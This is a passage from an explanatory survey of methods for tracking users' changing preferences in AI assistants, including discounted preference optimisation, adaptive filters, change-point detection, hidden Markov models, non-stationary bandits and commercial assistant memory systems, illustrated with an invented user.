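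A wide range of γ values worked well because the experiment supplied so much current data. At γ = 0.5, the effective sample size is three time steps, which is still 60 comparisons for estimating eight unknown numbers. At γ = 0.97, comparisons made after the change have 68% of the weight. Ruth may not make 60 choices between two kinds of food in a year, and at γ = 0.5 per choice, her effective sample size would be three choices.

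The language-model experiments used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. For one experiment, the researchers created 10,000 comparisons from the answers of people in different countries to survey questions on global issues. They labelled the first 33 time steps with American opinions and the last 33 with opinions from Germany, Japan or Brazil, and blended the two in between. They kept only answers whose popularity in the two countries differed by at least 0.2. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60% for all three countries, compared with about 55% for methods without decay. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn the change itself, made little difference.

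The next experiment simulated a sudden change in preferences, using 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and candidate answers. A program called PairRM chose the preferred answers before the change, and another called ArmoRM chose them afterwards. The researchers placed the change at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and varied the share of pairs on which the two programs disagreed from 50% to 100%. They again used γ = 0.95.

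NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every case. Ordinary DPO got worse as disagreement increased, and it fell further behind when the change came later. With a change at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons were current, but discounting gave them about 65% of the weight. If the programs disagreed on every pair, 80% of ordinary DPO's training labels were the reverse of the test labels. When the programs disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods performed about equally well. They also matched when there was no change, so with 10,000 comparisons an unnecessary discount did little harm.

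The last data set contained 15,000 training comparisons from a collection about helpful and harmless answers, with labels that shifted from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. When the shift was sudden, NS-DPO's advantage again grew as the shift came closer to the present. Across this experiment and the UltraFeedback one, the advantage was as large as 20 percentage points. When the shift was gradual, it was more than 10 points, though it depended on γ. The published formula for the gradual shift probably contains a misprint, because it starts with the safety labels and moves towards the helpfulness ones.

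For the sudden changes in this data set, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known time step of the change, *c*:

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − c)

This gives 0.86 for a change at step 66 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, every comparison from before the change has a weight below 1%. The formula uses the time of the change, which an assistant would not know unless the user told it. The results therefore show how well discounting can work with a well-chosen rate. The UltraFeedback results are the fairer test because they use one rate for all three change points.

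The labels in these experiments changed because they switched from one country or scoring program to another, not because anyone changed their mind. All the test pairs had labels from the new source. The Netflix test, by contrast, used ratings from real subscribers, many of whose tastes had changed only a little.

### Why the results differ

A simple calculation shows how the amount of data affects the value of old signals. Suppose a system has n_old signals from before a change and n_new from after it. Each signal has noise with standard deviation σ, and the change moved the preference by Δ. If the system averages all *n* signals, its expected squared error is:

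(n_old / n)² × Δ² + σ² / n

The first part is the bias from including old signals, and the second is the effect of noise. If the system averages only the new signals, the bias disappears but the noise part rises to σ² / n_new. Setting the two errors equal shows that dropping the old signals is better only when:

Δ > σ × √(1/n_old + 1/n_new)

If a Netflix subscriber has given comedies ten old ratings and five new ones, with noise of one star per rating, dropping the old ratings helps only when the subscriber's liking for comedies has moved by more than 0.55 stars. With 8,000 old and 2,000 new comparisons of a single shared preference, as in the latest UltraFeedback change, the threshold is only 0.025 times the noise. The exact threshold is different for exponential decay, which reduces the weight of old data instead of removing it.

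The Netflix data had many small changes at different times, spread over half a million people with about 200 ratings each. Son and colleagues gave their model thousands of comparisons and one large change that affected all of them at once. Discounting removed labels that were often wrong and reduced their model's precision only slightly. It reduced the Netflix models' precision much more, because the old ratings also helped to describe the films, and that information was still current.

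The two studies also compared discounting with different alternatives. Koren used a model that represented drift and single-day effects separately, while Son and colleagues mainly used methods that ignored time, along with the sliding window in the artificial problem. Their results show that, after a large reversal, discounting does much better than ignoring time, but not whether a model that represents the change would do better still.

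A personal assistant can face both situations with one user. Ruth's log has 110 old and 10 new choices between curry and stew. The assistant should drop the old choices if her chance of picking the curry has changed by more than about 15 percentage points. Her conversion raised that chance by 71 points, so the assistant should drop them. Suppose it also has 110 old and 10 new ratings of how spicy she likes her food, with noise of 2 points. If her taste for spice has moved by less than about 0.66 points, the assistant should keep all 120 ratings.

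## Models that estimate when and how fast a preference has changed

The case for dropping Ruth's old curry and stew choices relied on knowing when she became vegetarian. An assistant usually has to infer from the signals alone whether a preference has changed, when it changed, and how quickly it tends to change. Four families of models attempt this. Adaptive filters estimate the rate of change, change-point detectors estimate when a change happened, state models recognise a return to an earlier pattern, and bandit methods choose what to suggest next while they learn.

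### Filters that learn their own rate

A fixed discount factor is equivalent to a Kalman filter with a constant ratio of drift to noise. An adaptive filter estimates both quantities as signals arrive. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, write the filter's gain, which they call the learning rate, as follows:

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here *w* is the variance of the current estimate's error, *v* is the volatility and *s* is the variance of the noise. If w = 1, v = 1 and s = 4, the learning rate is 0.33. Raising v to 4 raises the learning rate to 0.56, because the preference has probably changed since the last signal. Keeping v at 1 and raising s to 16 lowers the learning rate to 0.11, because each signal is then less informative.

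Volatility and noise therefore call for opposite responses, but both make signals more scattered. Suppose Ruth's spice ratings have a noise variance of 4 and her taste has a drift variance of 0.04. Tom, another invented user, rates more carefully but his tastes are less settled, with a noise variance of 1 and a drift variance of 6.04. The difference between consecutive ratings has a variance of v + 2s, which is 8.04 for both users, but the best long-run learning rate is about 0.095 for Ruth and 0.87 for Tom.

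The order of the ratings distinguishes the two users. If noise pushes one of Ruth's ratings up, the next one will probably fall back, whereas a real change in Tom's taste carries over to his next rating. The correlation between successive differences in rating is −s / (v + 2s), or −0.50 for Ruth and −0.12 for Tom. Similarly, Piray and Daw point out that volatility increases the correlation between consecutive signals themselves, and noise reduces it. With ten ratings, chance can shift such a correlation by about 0.3, so users as different as Ruth and Tom are hard to tell apart at first. Smaller differences in volatility can take several dozen ratings to detect.

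Piray and Daw's model tracks many guesses at volatility and noise (*v*, *s*), about 100 in practice. It runs a Kalman filter for each guess and gives more weight to the guesses that predict the signals best. To see what happens when a model ignores one of the two quantities, they held the noise estimate at a small constant value. Added noise then raised the model's volatility estimate, so its learning rate rose when it should have fallen. Holding volatility constant caused the opposite error, with added volatility lowering the learning rate.

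Many earlier filters learn only volatility. In *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, Piray and Daw (2020) built one of these, the volatile Kalman filter, by adding a second error-correcting rule, for volatility, to the usual one for the estimate. An assistant that used such a filter for a user with erratic ratings would adjust to every one of them. People make this mistake too. In the experiment reported in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, volatility and noise varied independently, and participants learned faster when either one increased.

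The problem is different with yes/no signals, such as whether Ruth accepts a suggestion. If she accepts with probability *p*, the variance is p(1 − p), so the preference determines the noise. That leaves only volatility to estimate, although each answer carries less information than a rating.

Filters can also work with comparisons. Glicko, a rating system for chess players, gives each player a rating and an uncertainty. It resembles a Bradley–Terry model whose scores drift, and *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) notes that setting the drift rate to zero gives the static model. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) describes how Glicko-2, the successor to Glicko, adds a volatility for each player. If the players are dishes and each of Ruth's choices is a match, the curry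 and the stew can have different volatilities.

A simpler approach is to update the estimate of a preference at two fixed rates. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) combines a sliding window, which responds quickly, with a slower exponential average to track the reply length and formality that a user prefers. This avoids estimating volatility, but the designer still has to choose both rates.

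All these filters handle gradual drift better than a jump. After a jump, a filter that learns volatility raises its rate only once it has received several surprising signals. The rate then stays high for a while, so the filter overreacts to noise just after the user has settled into her new preference.

### Borrowing from other users

Few users give several dozen ratings on one matter. A hierarchical model compensates by treating each user as a variation on the population. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, built one for a phone app that suggests physical activity. The app had only a few opportunities a day to make a suggestion, and it judged each one by a noisy step count over the next 30 minutes. In their model, each user's parameters are the population's parameters plus a personal deviation:

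θ_user = θ_population + u

In the simplest case, where the population average is already well known, the best estimate for a user who has given *n* signals is a blend of her own average and the population's. The weight on her own average is:

n / (n + σ² / σ_u²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and σ_u² is the variance between users. If spiciness ratings have noise of 2 points and people's true tastes typically differ by 1 point, the ratio σ²/σ_u² is 4. Ruth's own average then gets 20% of the weight after one rating, 50% after four and 80% after 16. The more people's tastes differ, the more weight her own ratings get, from almost none if people barely differ to almost all if they differ enormously.

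Tomkins and colleagues' system, IntelligentPooling, estimates these variances from all users' data and keeps updating them, so it pools less when users differ more. In simulations based on an earlier trial, its regret was on average 26% lower than with the best existing methods. They also ran it in a live clinical trial. The model helps when data is scarce, but it doesn't account for changes over time because it keeps each user's parameters fixed.

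*A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (Gultekin and Paisley, 2015) combines pooling across users with drift. Like Koren's timeSVD++, the model describes each user and each film by a list of numbers, but both lists drift as in a Kalman filter. A new rating updates both the user's list and the film's. Other people's ratings therefore make the description of a film more accurate, so a single rating of it is more informative about the user. The drift rate can also change over time, and a designer can estimate it separately for each user or share one estimate among all of them. Sharing works better for a user with few signals, because she has given too few ratings to estimate her own drift rate.

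Pooling pulls estimates for unusual people towards the average. This is harmless for spice preferences but dangerous for Ruth's allergy, because most people can eat peanuts. A statement about an allergy has so little noise that it should outweigh the population average at once, but it will do so only if the designer gives such statements their own noise variance.

### Detecting a change point

When a preference jumps, the useful question is how many of the latest signals came after the jump. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, call this number the run length. Their algorithm stores a probability for every possible run length, along with a summary of the signals in that run. For each new signal, it does the following:

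1. For each possible run, it calculates how probable the new signal is, given only the signals in that run.
2. It multiplies the run's probability by that figure and by 1 − H, where *H* is the hazard rate. This is the case in which the run continues.
3. It multiplies by *H* instead and adds up the results over all runs. This is the case in which a change occurs and the run length returns to zero.
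4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and adds the signal to each run's summary.

The output is a probability for each run length and a prediction that averages over all of them. Suppose an assistant has 20 signals, all orders of meat, and then vegetarian orders begin. The hazard rate is 1/50 per signal, or about one change a year for someone who orders once a week. The prior is uniform, so before any signals every probability of a vegetarian order is equally likely. Under that prior, if *k* of *n* signals were vegetarian, the probability that the next one is vegetarian is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

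If nothing has changed, the first vegetarian order had a probability of 1/22. If a change came just before it, the old orders are irrelevant and the probability was 1/2. The evidence thus favours a change by 11 to 1, but the prior odds were 1 to 49, so the posterior odds are 11 to 49, a probability of 18%. Considering only this one possible change point, the figures for further vegetarian orders are:

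| Contradictions in a row | Probability of the run without a change | Probability of the run after a change | Probability that a change occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 91% |

Under exponential decay with γ = 0.95, it takes 14 new signals to outweigh a long history and 10 to outweigh these 20 orders. After three vegetarian orders, the discounted average puts the chance that the next order is vegetarian at 21%, while the change-point model puts it at 74%. The change-point model responds faster because its estimate depends on how surprising the signals are, whereas exponential decay weights them only by age.

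A noisier history slows detection. Before her conversion, Ruth picked the curry over the stew about 30 times in 110, so a few curries in a row were not unusual. With the same hazard rate and prior, three consecutive curries put the probability of a change at only 18%, and it takes seven to reach 93%. After ten, the model gives a 91% probability that she will pick the curry next. Exponential decay gave the same estimate at γ = 0.80, but its effective sample size never exceeds nine, whereas the change-point model can keep averaging every choice since the change.

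The designer has to supply the hazard rate. If it were 1/500 instead of 1/50 in the example with 20 meat orders, the probability of a change would be 50% after three vegetarian orders and 83% after four. A tenfold error in the hazard rate therefore delays detection by only about one order when the history is this consistent. The hazard rate can also depend on the run length. If it falls as the run gets longer, as it does when preferences have mixed lifespans, the model is slower to drop a preference that has lasted for years.

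Each new signal adds another possible run length and so more computation. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely run lengths, for example those with a combined probability below one in 10,000, which keeps the average computation per signal roughly proportional to the typical run length. They tested the algorithm on measurements from an oil well, stock-market returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, which had 4,050 measurements, the estimated resets closely matched the abrupt changes. Most users will give far fewer signals about any one matter.

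### Adaptive windows and temporary exceptions

An adaptive window avoids the need for a hazard rate. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent signals and considers every way of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. It drops the older part if the averages of the two differ by more than:

√[(1 / 2m) × ln(4n / δ)], where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

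*n* is the total number of signals in the window, and δ is the false-alarm rate the designer will accept. The window grows while signals are consistent, so the estimate becomes more precise. The window shrinks after a change.

With δ = 0.05, ADWIN drops the 20 meat orders after five vegetarian ones and Ruth's 110 old choices after about ten curries. It is slower than the Bayesian method in both examples because its threshold must limit false alarms for any pattern of signals, without assumptions about how often preferences change.

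*SPRInG* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It scores how novel each interaction is compared with what the model has already learned about the user, and trains the model further only on the interactions that appear to show a real change. This filters out much of the noise, but novelty alone doesn't show whether a change will last, because the first order in a temporary diet is as novel as the first in a permanent one.

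All these detectors handle temporary exceptions poorly. Suppose Ruth orders dinner every day, and her last 20 orders were spicy before she fell ill and switched to rice and soup. By the third day of her illness diet, the Bayesian detector puts the probability of a change at 91%. This is right in one sense, since the process behind her orders has changed. But Adams and MacKay assume that the preferences before and after a change are independent, so the model learns her new diet from scratch. When she recovers, it detects a second change and starts from scratch again, although it had an accurate record of her tastes three weeks earlier.

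Some versions of the method, such as the one in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021), allow for outliers. That helps with an isolated odd signal, but 21 consistent orders do not look like outliers. An assistant that waited long enough to rule out a three-week illness would respond more slowly than one using exponential decay at γ = 0.95. A better solution is to keep what the assistant learned before the change and let the model return to it.

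### Preferences that return

A hidden Markov model does this by assuming that a user moves among a limited number of states. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models for Sequential Recommendation* (2018) applies such models to changing preferences. Each has three parts: the chance of starting in each state, the chance of moving from one state to another, and the chance of each signal in each state. The assistant never observes the state directly. After each signal, it updates the probability of every state:

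P(state j now) ∝ P(signal | state j) × Σ_i P(state i before) × P(move from i to j)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must then be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose Ruth has a usual state and an ill state. Each day, she has a 1% chance of falling ill before the next dinner if she is well, and a 10% chance of recovering if she is ill. She orders plain food 5% of the time when well and 90% of the time when ill.

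After a long run of ordinary orders, one plain dinner raises the probability that she is ill to about 17%, two to 77% and three to 98%. This model therefore detects the change about as fast as the change-point model does. The two models differ when she recovers. One ordinary dinner raises the probability of her usual state to 53%, and a second raises it to 93%. The assistant can then use everything it had learned about her usual tastes, including preferences that those two dinners did not involve.

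The model can estimate its probabilities from past signals, but it needs data from several visits to a state to estimate how often that state occurs and how long it lasts, and Ruth has been ill only once. The standard model also gives each state a constant chance of ending, which suits illness poorly because recovery becomes more likely as the weeks pass. If she enters a state that the model does not include, such as vegetarianism, the model will assign her signals to whichever existing state fits best, even if the fit is poor.

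A state that is new for Ruth may already be familiar from other users. *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (2021) groups users with shared tastes and tests which users have moved to a different group. If Ruth's orders place her among vegetarians, a system can infer that she may want to avoid gelatine before she mentions it. *Unifying Clustered and Non-stationary Bandits* (2020) also combines pooling across users with change detection. Its limit on regret has three parts: the regret of an algorithm that knows every change and every group, the regret added by detecting changes late, and the regret added by putting users in the wrong group.

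Predictable returns call for a calendar. A hidden Markov model with constant probabilities would be no more likely to expect Ruth's gift requests in December than in June. A periodic term can represent a smooth yearly cycle, such as a liking for soup that peaks in winter:

preference on day t = baseline + a × cos(2πt / 365) + b × sin(2πt / 365)

This curve is too smooth for an interest that lasts one month, so the designer would have to add faster cycles or a separate term for December. Either way, one December can't show whether an interest is annual. An interest equally likely to return in any month would return in December one time in 12, so its return in a second December is fairly good evidence that it is annual, and its return in a third is much better evidence. An assistant can avoid the wait by learning from other users that people often want gift ideas in December.

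Many returning preferences depend on circumstances other than the date. A context-dependent model takes those circumstances as inputs. Tomkins and colleagues, for example, used the time of day, day of the week, temperature, location and recent activity. If someone wants short answers while travelling and detailed ones at her desk, such a model represents two stable preferences, while a change-point detector reports a new change on every trip. Users sometimes state the condition themselves. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to detect changes and instructs it not to count a remark such as liking something "when tired" as a change.

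Adding contexts leaves less data for each one. With ten equally common contexts, each receives a tenth of the signals. The hierarchical formula can also help here, by blending Ruth's average in each context with her average over all contexts. No such model can use a circumstance that the assistant doesn't observe, such as Ruth's illness, which she didn't mention.

The assistant's own behaviour can also affect how a user's preferences change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses a model in which the chance that a user moves from one hidden state to another depends on which items the system has shown. A model that ignores this may attribute to the user a change that the recommendations helped cause.

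### Learning from choices while acting

The models described so far assume that the assistant receives signals whatever it does. In a bandit problem, the signals depend on which options it tries. If it stops suggesting curry because Ruth used to prefer stew, it may never find out that she now prefers curry. It therefore has to retry options that seem worse, even though it may make a poor suggestion.

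Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms decide when to retry an option by giving it a score, its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and choosing the option with the highest score. The standard version assumes that preferences never change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed a discounted version and introduced one with a sliding window. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted score for an option is:

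discounted average reward + 2 × √(ξ × ln n / N)

Here *N* is the total discounted weight of that option's past trials, *n* is the same total for all options, and ξ is a constant that the designer sets. While an option goes untried, its *N* shrinks and its bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again. At γ = 0.95, *N* falls to 10% of its value after 45 rounds, which makes the bonus about three times as large. The sliding-window version has the same effect because old trials drop out of the count.

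Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 rounds with three options whose chances of success were 50%, 30% and 40%. The third option's chance rose to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. The standard algorithm detected the improvement quickly because its estimate of the third option was still uncertain, but after round 5,000 it took a very long time to return to the first option. The discounted and sliding-window versions adapted much better over the whole test, with little difference between them.

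In another simulation, an option's chance of success rose and fell in a regular cycle. Both versions followed the cycle, while the standard algorithm failed to identify the better option. But neither version stored the cycle's length, so neither could suggest gifts to Ruth on 1 December before she asked.

To choose the best discount factor, the designer needs to know the number of changes in advance:

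γ = 1 − ¼ × √(number of changes / number of rounds)

Over 1,000 suggestions, the half-life is about 62 suggestions if there are two changes and about 19 if there are 20. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives a corresponding formula based on the variation budget.

An algorithm that is prepared for preferences to change performs worse when they stay the same. When preferences are stable, the regret of the best algorithms grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*. Garivier and Moulines proved that if preferences may change, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. An algorithm with logarithmic regret under stable preferences can have regret of order T/ln T after a change, because it retries poor options too rarely to notice that one has improved. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, ln T is about 9, √T is 100 and T/ln T is about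 1,100.

If the number of changes and the differences between options are fixed, the discounted algorithm's regret is within a logarithmic factor of √T with the right γ. The worst case is larger if the differences can be arbitrarily small, which explains Mendelson and Tadmor's higher figure for sliding windows.

Bandit methods can also include a change-point model. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combines Adams and MacKay's run lengths with Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is currently the best. Such randomness can keep a system from settling on an option too early. *PREFER* (2026), which summarises product reviews according to each reader's interests, was tested on a simulated reader whose interest moved from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions lagged behind the change,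 but the one that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better.

An assistant should not explore every option. Suggesting a curry Ruth doesn't want wastes a few seconds of her time, but suggesting peanuts to check whether she is still allergic could seriously harm her. A designer has to exclude such options from exploration, because the standard formulas only trade off one reward against another.

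### What is possible without knowing the drift

Users often find it easier to compare two options than to rate one. In a dueling bandit, the system shows two options and learns which one the user prefers. Its regret in each round is the current best option's average probability of beating each option shown, minus one half.

Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked how well an algorithm can do if it doesn't know how often preferences change. They count only significant shifts. An option becomes unsafe when its total regret over some stretch of *n* rounds reaches √(K × n), where *K* is the number of options, and a significant shift occurs once every option has become unsafe. With five options, an option becomes unsafe if the best option would beat it about 72% of the time over 100 rounds, or about 57% of the time over 1,000 rounds.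 Many small changes of mind don't count, because an algorithm could have kept showing the same option without losing much.

Their algorithm needs neither the number of significant shifts nor their dates. If there are *L* of them in *T* rounds, its expected regret is at most:

C × (ln T)³ × √(K × (L + 1) × T)

Here *C* is a constant. The guarantee requires the options to have a ranking in every round, but the ranking can change between rounds. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X's advantage over Z must be at least as large as both X's advantage over Y and Y's advantage over Z, and no larger than their sum. Bradley–Terry preferences always meet these conditions, even when the options' scores change.

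The guarantee is impossible without both conditions. Suk and Agarwal describe a user whose preferences switch at random in every round between two rankings of three options. The first option always beats the third in one ranking and always loses to it in the other. The second option is always a close runner-up, so showing it every time would add almost no regret. But whichever pair the system shows, the user is equally likely to choose either option, so the system can't learn from the answers which option is safe. For some users of this kind, any algorithm's regret is at least T/8, even though no significant shift ever occurs. If the two rankings depended on something the assistant could observe, such as whether the user was at work, a context-dependent model could avoid the problem.

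The positive result is also of limited use to a single person. With five options and 1,000 comparisons, the formula limits regret to about 23,000 times *C*, but regret can't exceed 500 anyway. If *C* were 1, the guarantee would become informative only after about two billion comparisons. The algorithm may do much better in practice than its guarantee, but the proof does not show that it will.

In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) found the same difficulty in MASTER, a general method for adapting to change without knowing its rate. MASTER runs copies of a learning algorithm over different lengths of time and restarts them when a test detects a change. They proved that its tests can't detect anything unless the method is set to run for at least 1.24 billion steps. At 50 signals a day, this would take about 68,000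 years. In their simulations of abrupt changes, algorithms that restarted after a dedicated change-detection test consistently did better than MASTER.

Another approach is to learn the window length. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) describes a "bandit-over-bandit" method that adapts a sliding window to an unknown variation budget. Under certain conditions, its regret is of order T^(2/3) × P^(1/3) + T^(3/4), where *P* is the total distance the preferences move. The second term does not shrink when the preferences move less, so it can dominate for a user whose preferences are nearly stable.

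No method can drive its average regret to zero if preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, because there is always something new to learn. The guarantees are useful only when changes are rare or become smaller over time.

### What each method needs

The four families differ in what a designer must specify and in how much evidence they need. The figures in the table come from the examples above and would be higher for noisier signals.

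| Method | What the designer has to supply | Signals needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive filter | A model of drift and noise, and how quickly each can change | Several dozen per preference, or fewer with pooling | Lags after a jump |
| Change-point detector | A hazard rate or a false-alarm rate | 3–10 after a change, plus a record from before it | Treats a temporary exception as a new preference |
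| Hidden Markov model | The number of states | Several visits to each state, then 2 or 3 signals to recognise it | Misreads a state it does not include |
| Periodic or context-dependent model | The length of the cycle or the relevant circumstances | At least two cycles, or several signals in each context | Cannot use a circumstance it does not observe |
| Discounted or sliding-window bandit | The number of changes or the variation budget | Repeated trials of every option | Has to keep making suggestions that may be poor |

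A change-point detector that keeps its old estimates is a reasonable starting point for preferences that Ruth signals every day or week, such as her choice of dinner. An adaptive filter suits her taste for spice, which drifts, and a calendar term suits her gift requests. Data from other users can supply the initial hazard rates, volatilities and states for all three.

None of these models can learn much from something a user says only once. Ruth's allergy is a single signal, so a model has no run length to estimate and no scatter from which to separate volatility from noise. She also said only once that she had become vegetarian, but that statement gave the date and direction of the change more precisely than a detector could infer them from seven curries. To use it, an assistant has to understand what she said and record which of her earlier preferences it replaces. *HyperTrace* (2026) is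 a step towards this because it runs a filter over hypotheses written in ordinary language.

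## How assistant memories record that a preference has changed

When Ruth says she has become vegetarian, a language model can identify the change from that one sentence. But the model won't have this information in later conversations unless the assistant stores it and supplies it again.

Most assistants record changed preferences in notes. A language model, called the writer, turns parts of a conversation into short statements, such as "Ruth is vegetarian". The assistant stores each note with its date and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. When Ruth makes a request, the assistant finds the notes whose embeddings are most similar to the request's and gives them to the model that answers, called the reader. The reader usually receives the notes without the conversations they came from. It can therefore miss even a clearly announced change if the writer words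 the note misleadingly or the search returns an older note that contradicts the new one.

### Recency scores and forgetting curves

Early designs used age to deal with old notes. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town, a language model controlled each character using a stored record of that character's experiences. The program ranked these memories by relevance to the situation, importance and recency, with the recency score falling exponentially from the last time the character retrieved the memory. Many of the memories were observations of events, which stay true, so recency only had to indicate which ones were worth considering.

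MemoryBank, from the same year, used this forgetting curve:

strength = e^(−t/S)

Here *t* is the time since the system last recalled the memory. *S* starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall, so a memory recalled five times fades six times as slowly as one never recalled. This imitates the way people remember what they rehearse, but it also strengthens outdated preferences that the assistant keeps using.

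### How commercial assistants update memories

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming* that these entries tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. The technology news site Thurrott (2026) also quotes an explanation that saved memories could contradict one another.

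In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which builds memories from many past chats. The version it began releasing on 4 June 2026 also revises memories as time passes. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Time decay would have made the original note less prominent without correcting it. OpenAI reports that the newer version does substantially better on the company's own tests of questions whose answers depend on the passage of time.

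Users can correct ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers or select "Don't mention this again". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the second option reduces future references to the information but does not delete its source. Some users can also switch back to the older list of saved memories.

Anthropic's Claude used to summarise a user's conversations every 24 hours. Since an update announced on 25 August 2026, it has saved individual topics during the conversation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and Claude knows this in the next conversation. Users can read, edit or delete each topic. Gemini also remembers key details and preferences from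 past chats, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

Privacy rules can affect what an assistant remembers more than any decay rate does. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health. Users can choose to include them, but the setting is not retroactive, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If Ruth mentioned her peanut allergy while the setting was off, Claude's memory does not contain it. With a paid plan, she could ask Claude to search her old chats, but she is unlikely to think of that when she wants a dessert recipe.

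### How notes lose signs that a fact is temporary

A memory note can be accurate and still mislead a later reader. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle the present progressive when writing memory notes. This verb form, as in "I am working at Corvida", often suggests that a situation is temporary, whereas "I work at Corvida" presents it as settled. They gave writer models pairs of conversations that differed only in the verb form and asked for memory notes.

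In 210 of 381 pairs, the model writing the memory changed "am working" to "works" and left the other version unchanged. The reverse never happened. The pairs came from three models, but all 11 models tested showed the same one-way loss. Three existing memory systems also showed it when using their own procedures. Mem0 lost the progressive in 49 of 128 notes, Graphiti in 47 of 95, and Letta in 62 of 90. These rates come from invented sentences about eight kinds of fact, so they don't show how often the loss occurs in ordinary use. The three main models also lost the progressive in 5 to 9 of the 27 to 29 real statements that had no other sign of being temporary.

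Suppose Ruth, while ill, tells her assistant, "I'm eating plain rice and soup." If the assistant stores "Ruth eats plain rice and soup", her temporary diet will look like a lasting taste. Adding "at the moment" might not help, because the memory system mem0 removed that phrase from 104 of 128 notes, usually leaving a date instead. A date would show how old Ruth's statement is, but not that she expected the diet to end.

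To see whether the verb affects readers, Panthi and colleagues edited only the verbs in notes that mem0 had written. Changing "is working" to "works" raised three readers' estimates that the fact was still true by 18 to 37 points out of 100. The effect on behaviour was less consistent in another test, where a reader could either act on a note or first ask the user to confirm it. GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and Kimi K2.6 showed the opposite. Some readers always asked about notes more than a month old, whatever the verb.

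Telling the writer to preserve tense solved the problem for two models but made it worse for two others. A more promising remedy was to store the user's own words with a short summary, the verb form and the date. With ordinary notes, GLM-5.2 acted on the "works" version alone in 23 pairs and the "is working" version alone in 19, so it barely distinguished them. With the fuller records, the figures were 113 and 18. The researchers did not test whether asking more often improved results for users.

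### Categories, slots and event dates

Accurate wording does not tell the assistant which notes later ones have replaced. Fortunate Recall, the system that Mullick and Tüzün built, records this explicitly. When it stores a fact, a language model labels it with a category, a "slot", a state such as active or superseded, and the date of any event it concerns. Ten categories cover different kinds of fact, and an eleventh takes everything else. Five of them are:

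| Category | Half-life (days) | How facts change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 19 | New facts add to old ones unless they clearly contradict them |
| Health | 12 | Lasting conditions are treated like identity, and short illnesses expire |
| Preferences and habits | 6 | A new fact replaces an old one in the same slot |
| Obligations | 5 | A deadline becomes more prominent as it approaches, then expires |
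| Logistics | 4 | Arrangements expire after the event |

A slot combines a subject with an attribute, such as Ruth and the milk in her coffee. If she switches from oat milk to soy, the new fact supersedes the old one because both have the same slot. Her sister's preference for soy milk is a fact about a different subject, so it does not affect the system's record of Ruth's preference.

Mullick and Tüzün's model of a note's relevance multiplies six quantities:

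relevance ∝ e^(βσ) × ρ × 2^(−age / half-life) × V × Ω × M

Here σ is the note's similarity to the request, and β sets how much similarity counts. ρ measures how well the note's category suits the request. *V* depends on the event date, if there is one. *M* is 1 if the note's state suits the question and 0 if it doesn't, so Ruth's old diet is available for "What did I use to eat?" but not for "What do I eat?". Ω is the share of the note's weight that survives later notes in the same slot:

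Ω = (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × …

Each γ measures how strongly a later note replaces this one. If Ruth says she is thinking of switching to soy, γ might be 0.3, and her oat-milk preference would keep 70% of its weight. If she says she has switched, γ is close to 1 and the old preference loses nearly all its weight. In practice, the system marks the old fact inactive after a confident contradiction and keeps both facts after a tentative one. Because the model multiplies these quantities, a note is excluded if any of them is zero, however recent or similar it is. With a weighted sum, a high similarity score could make up for the zero.

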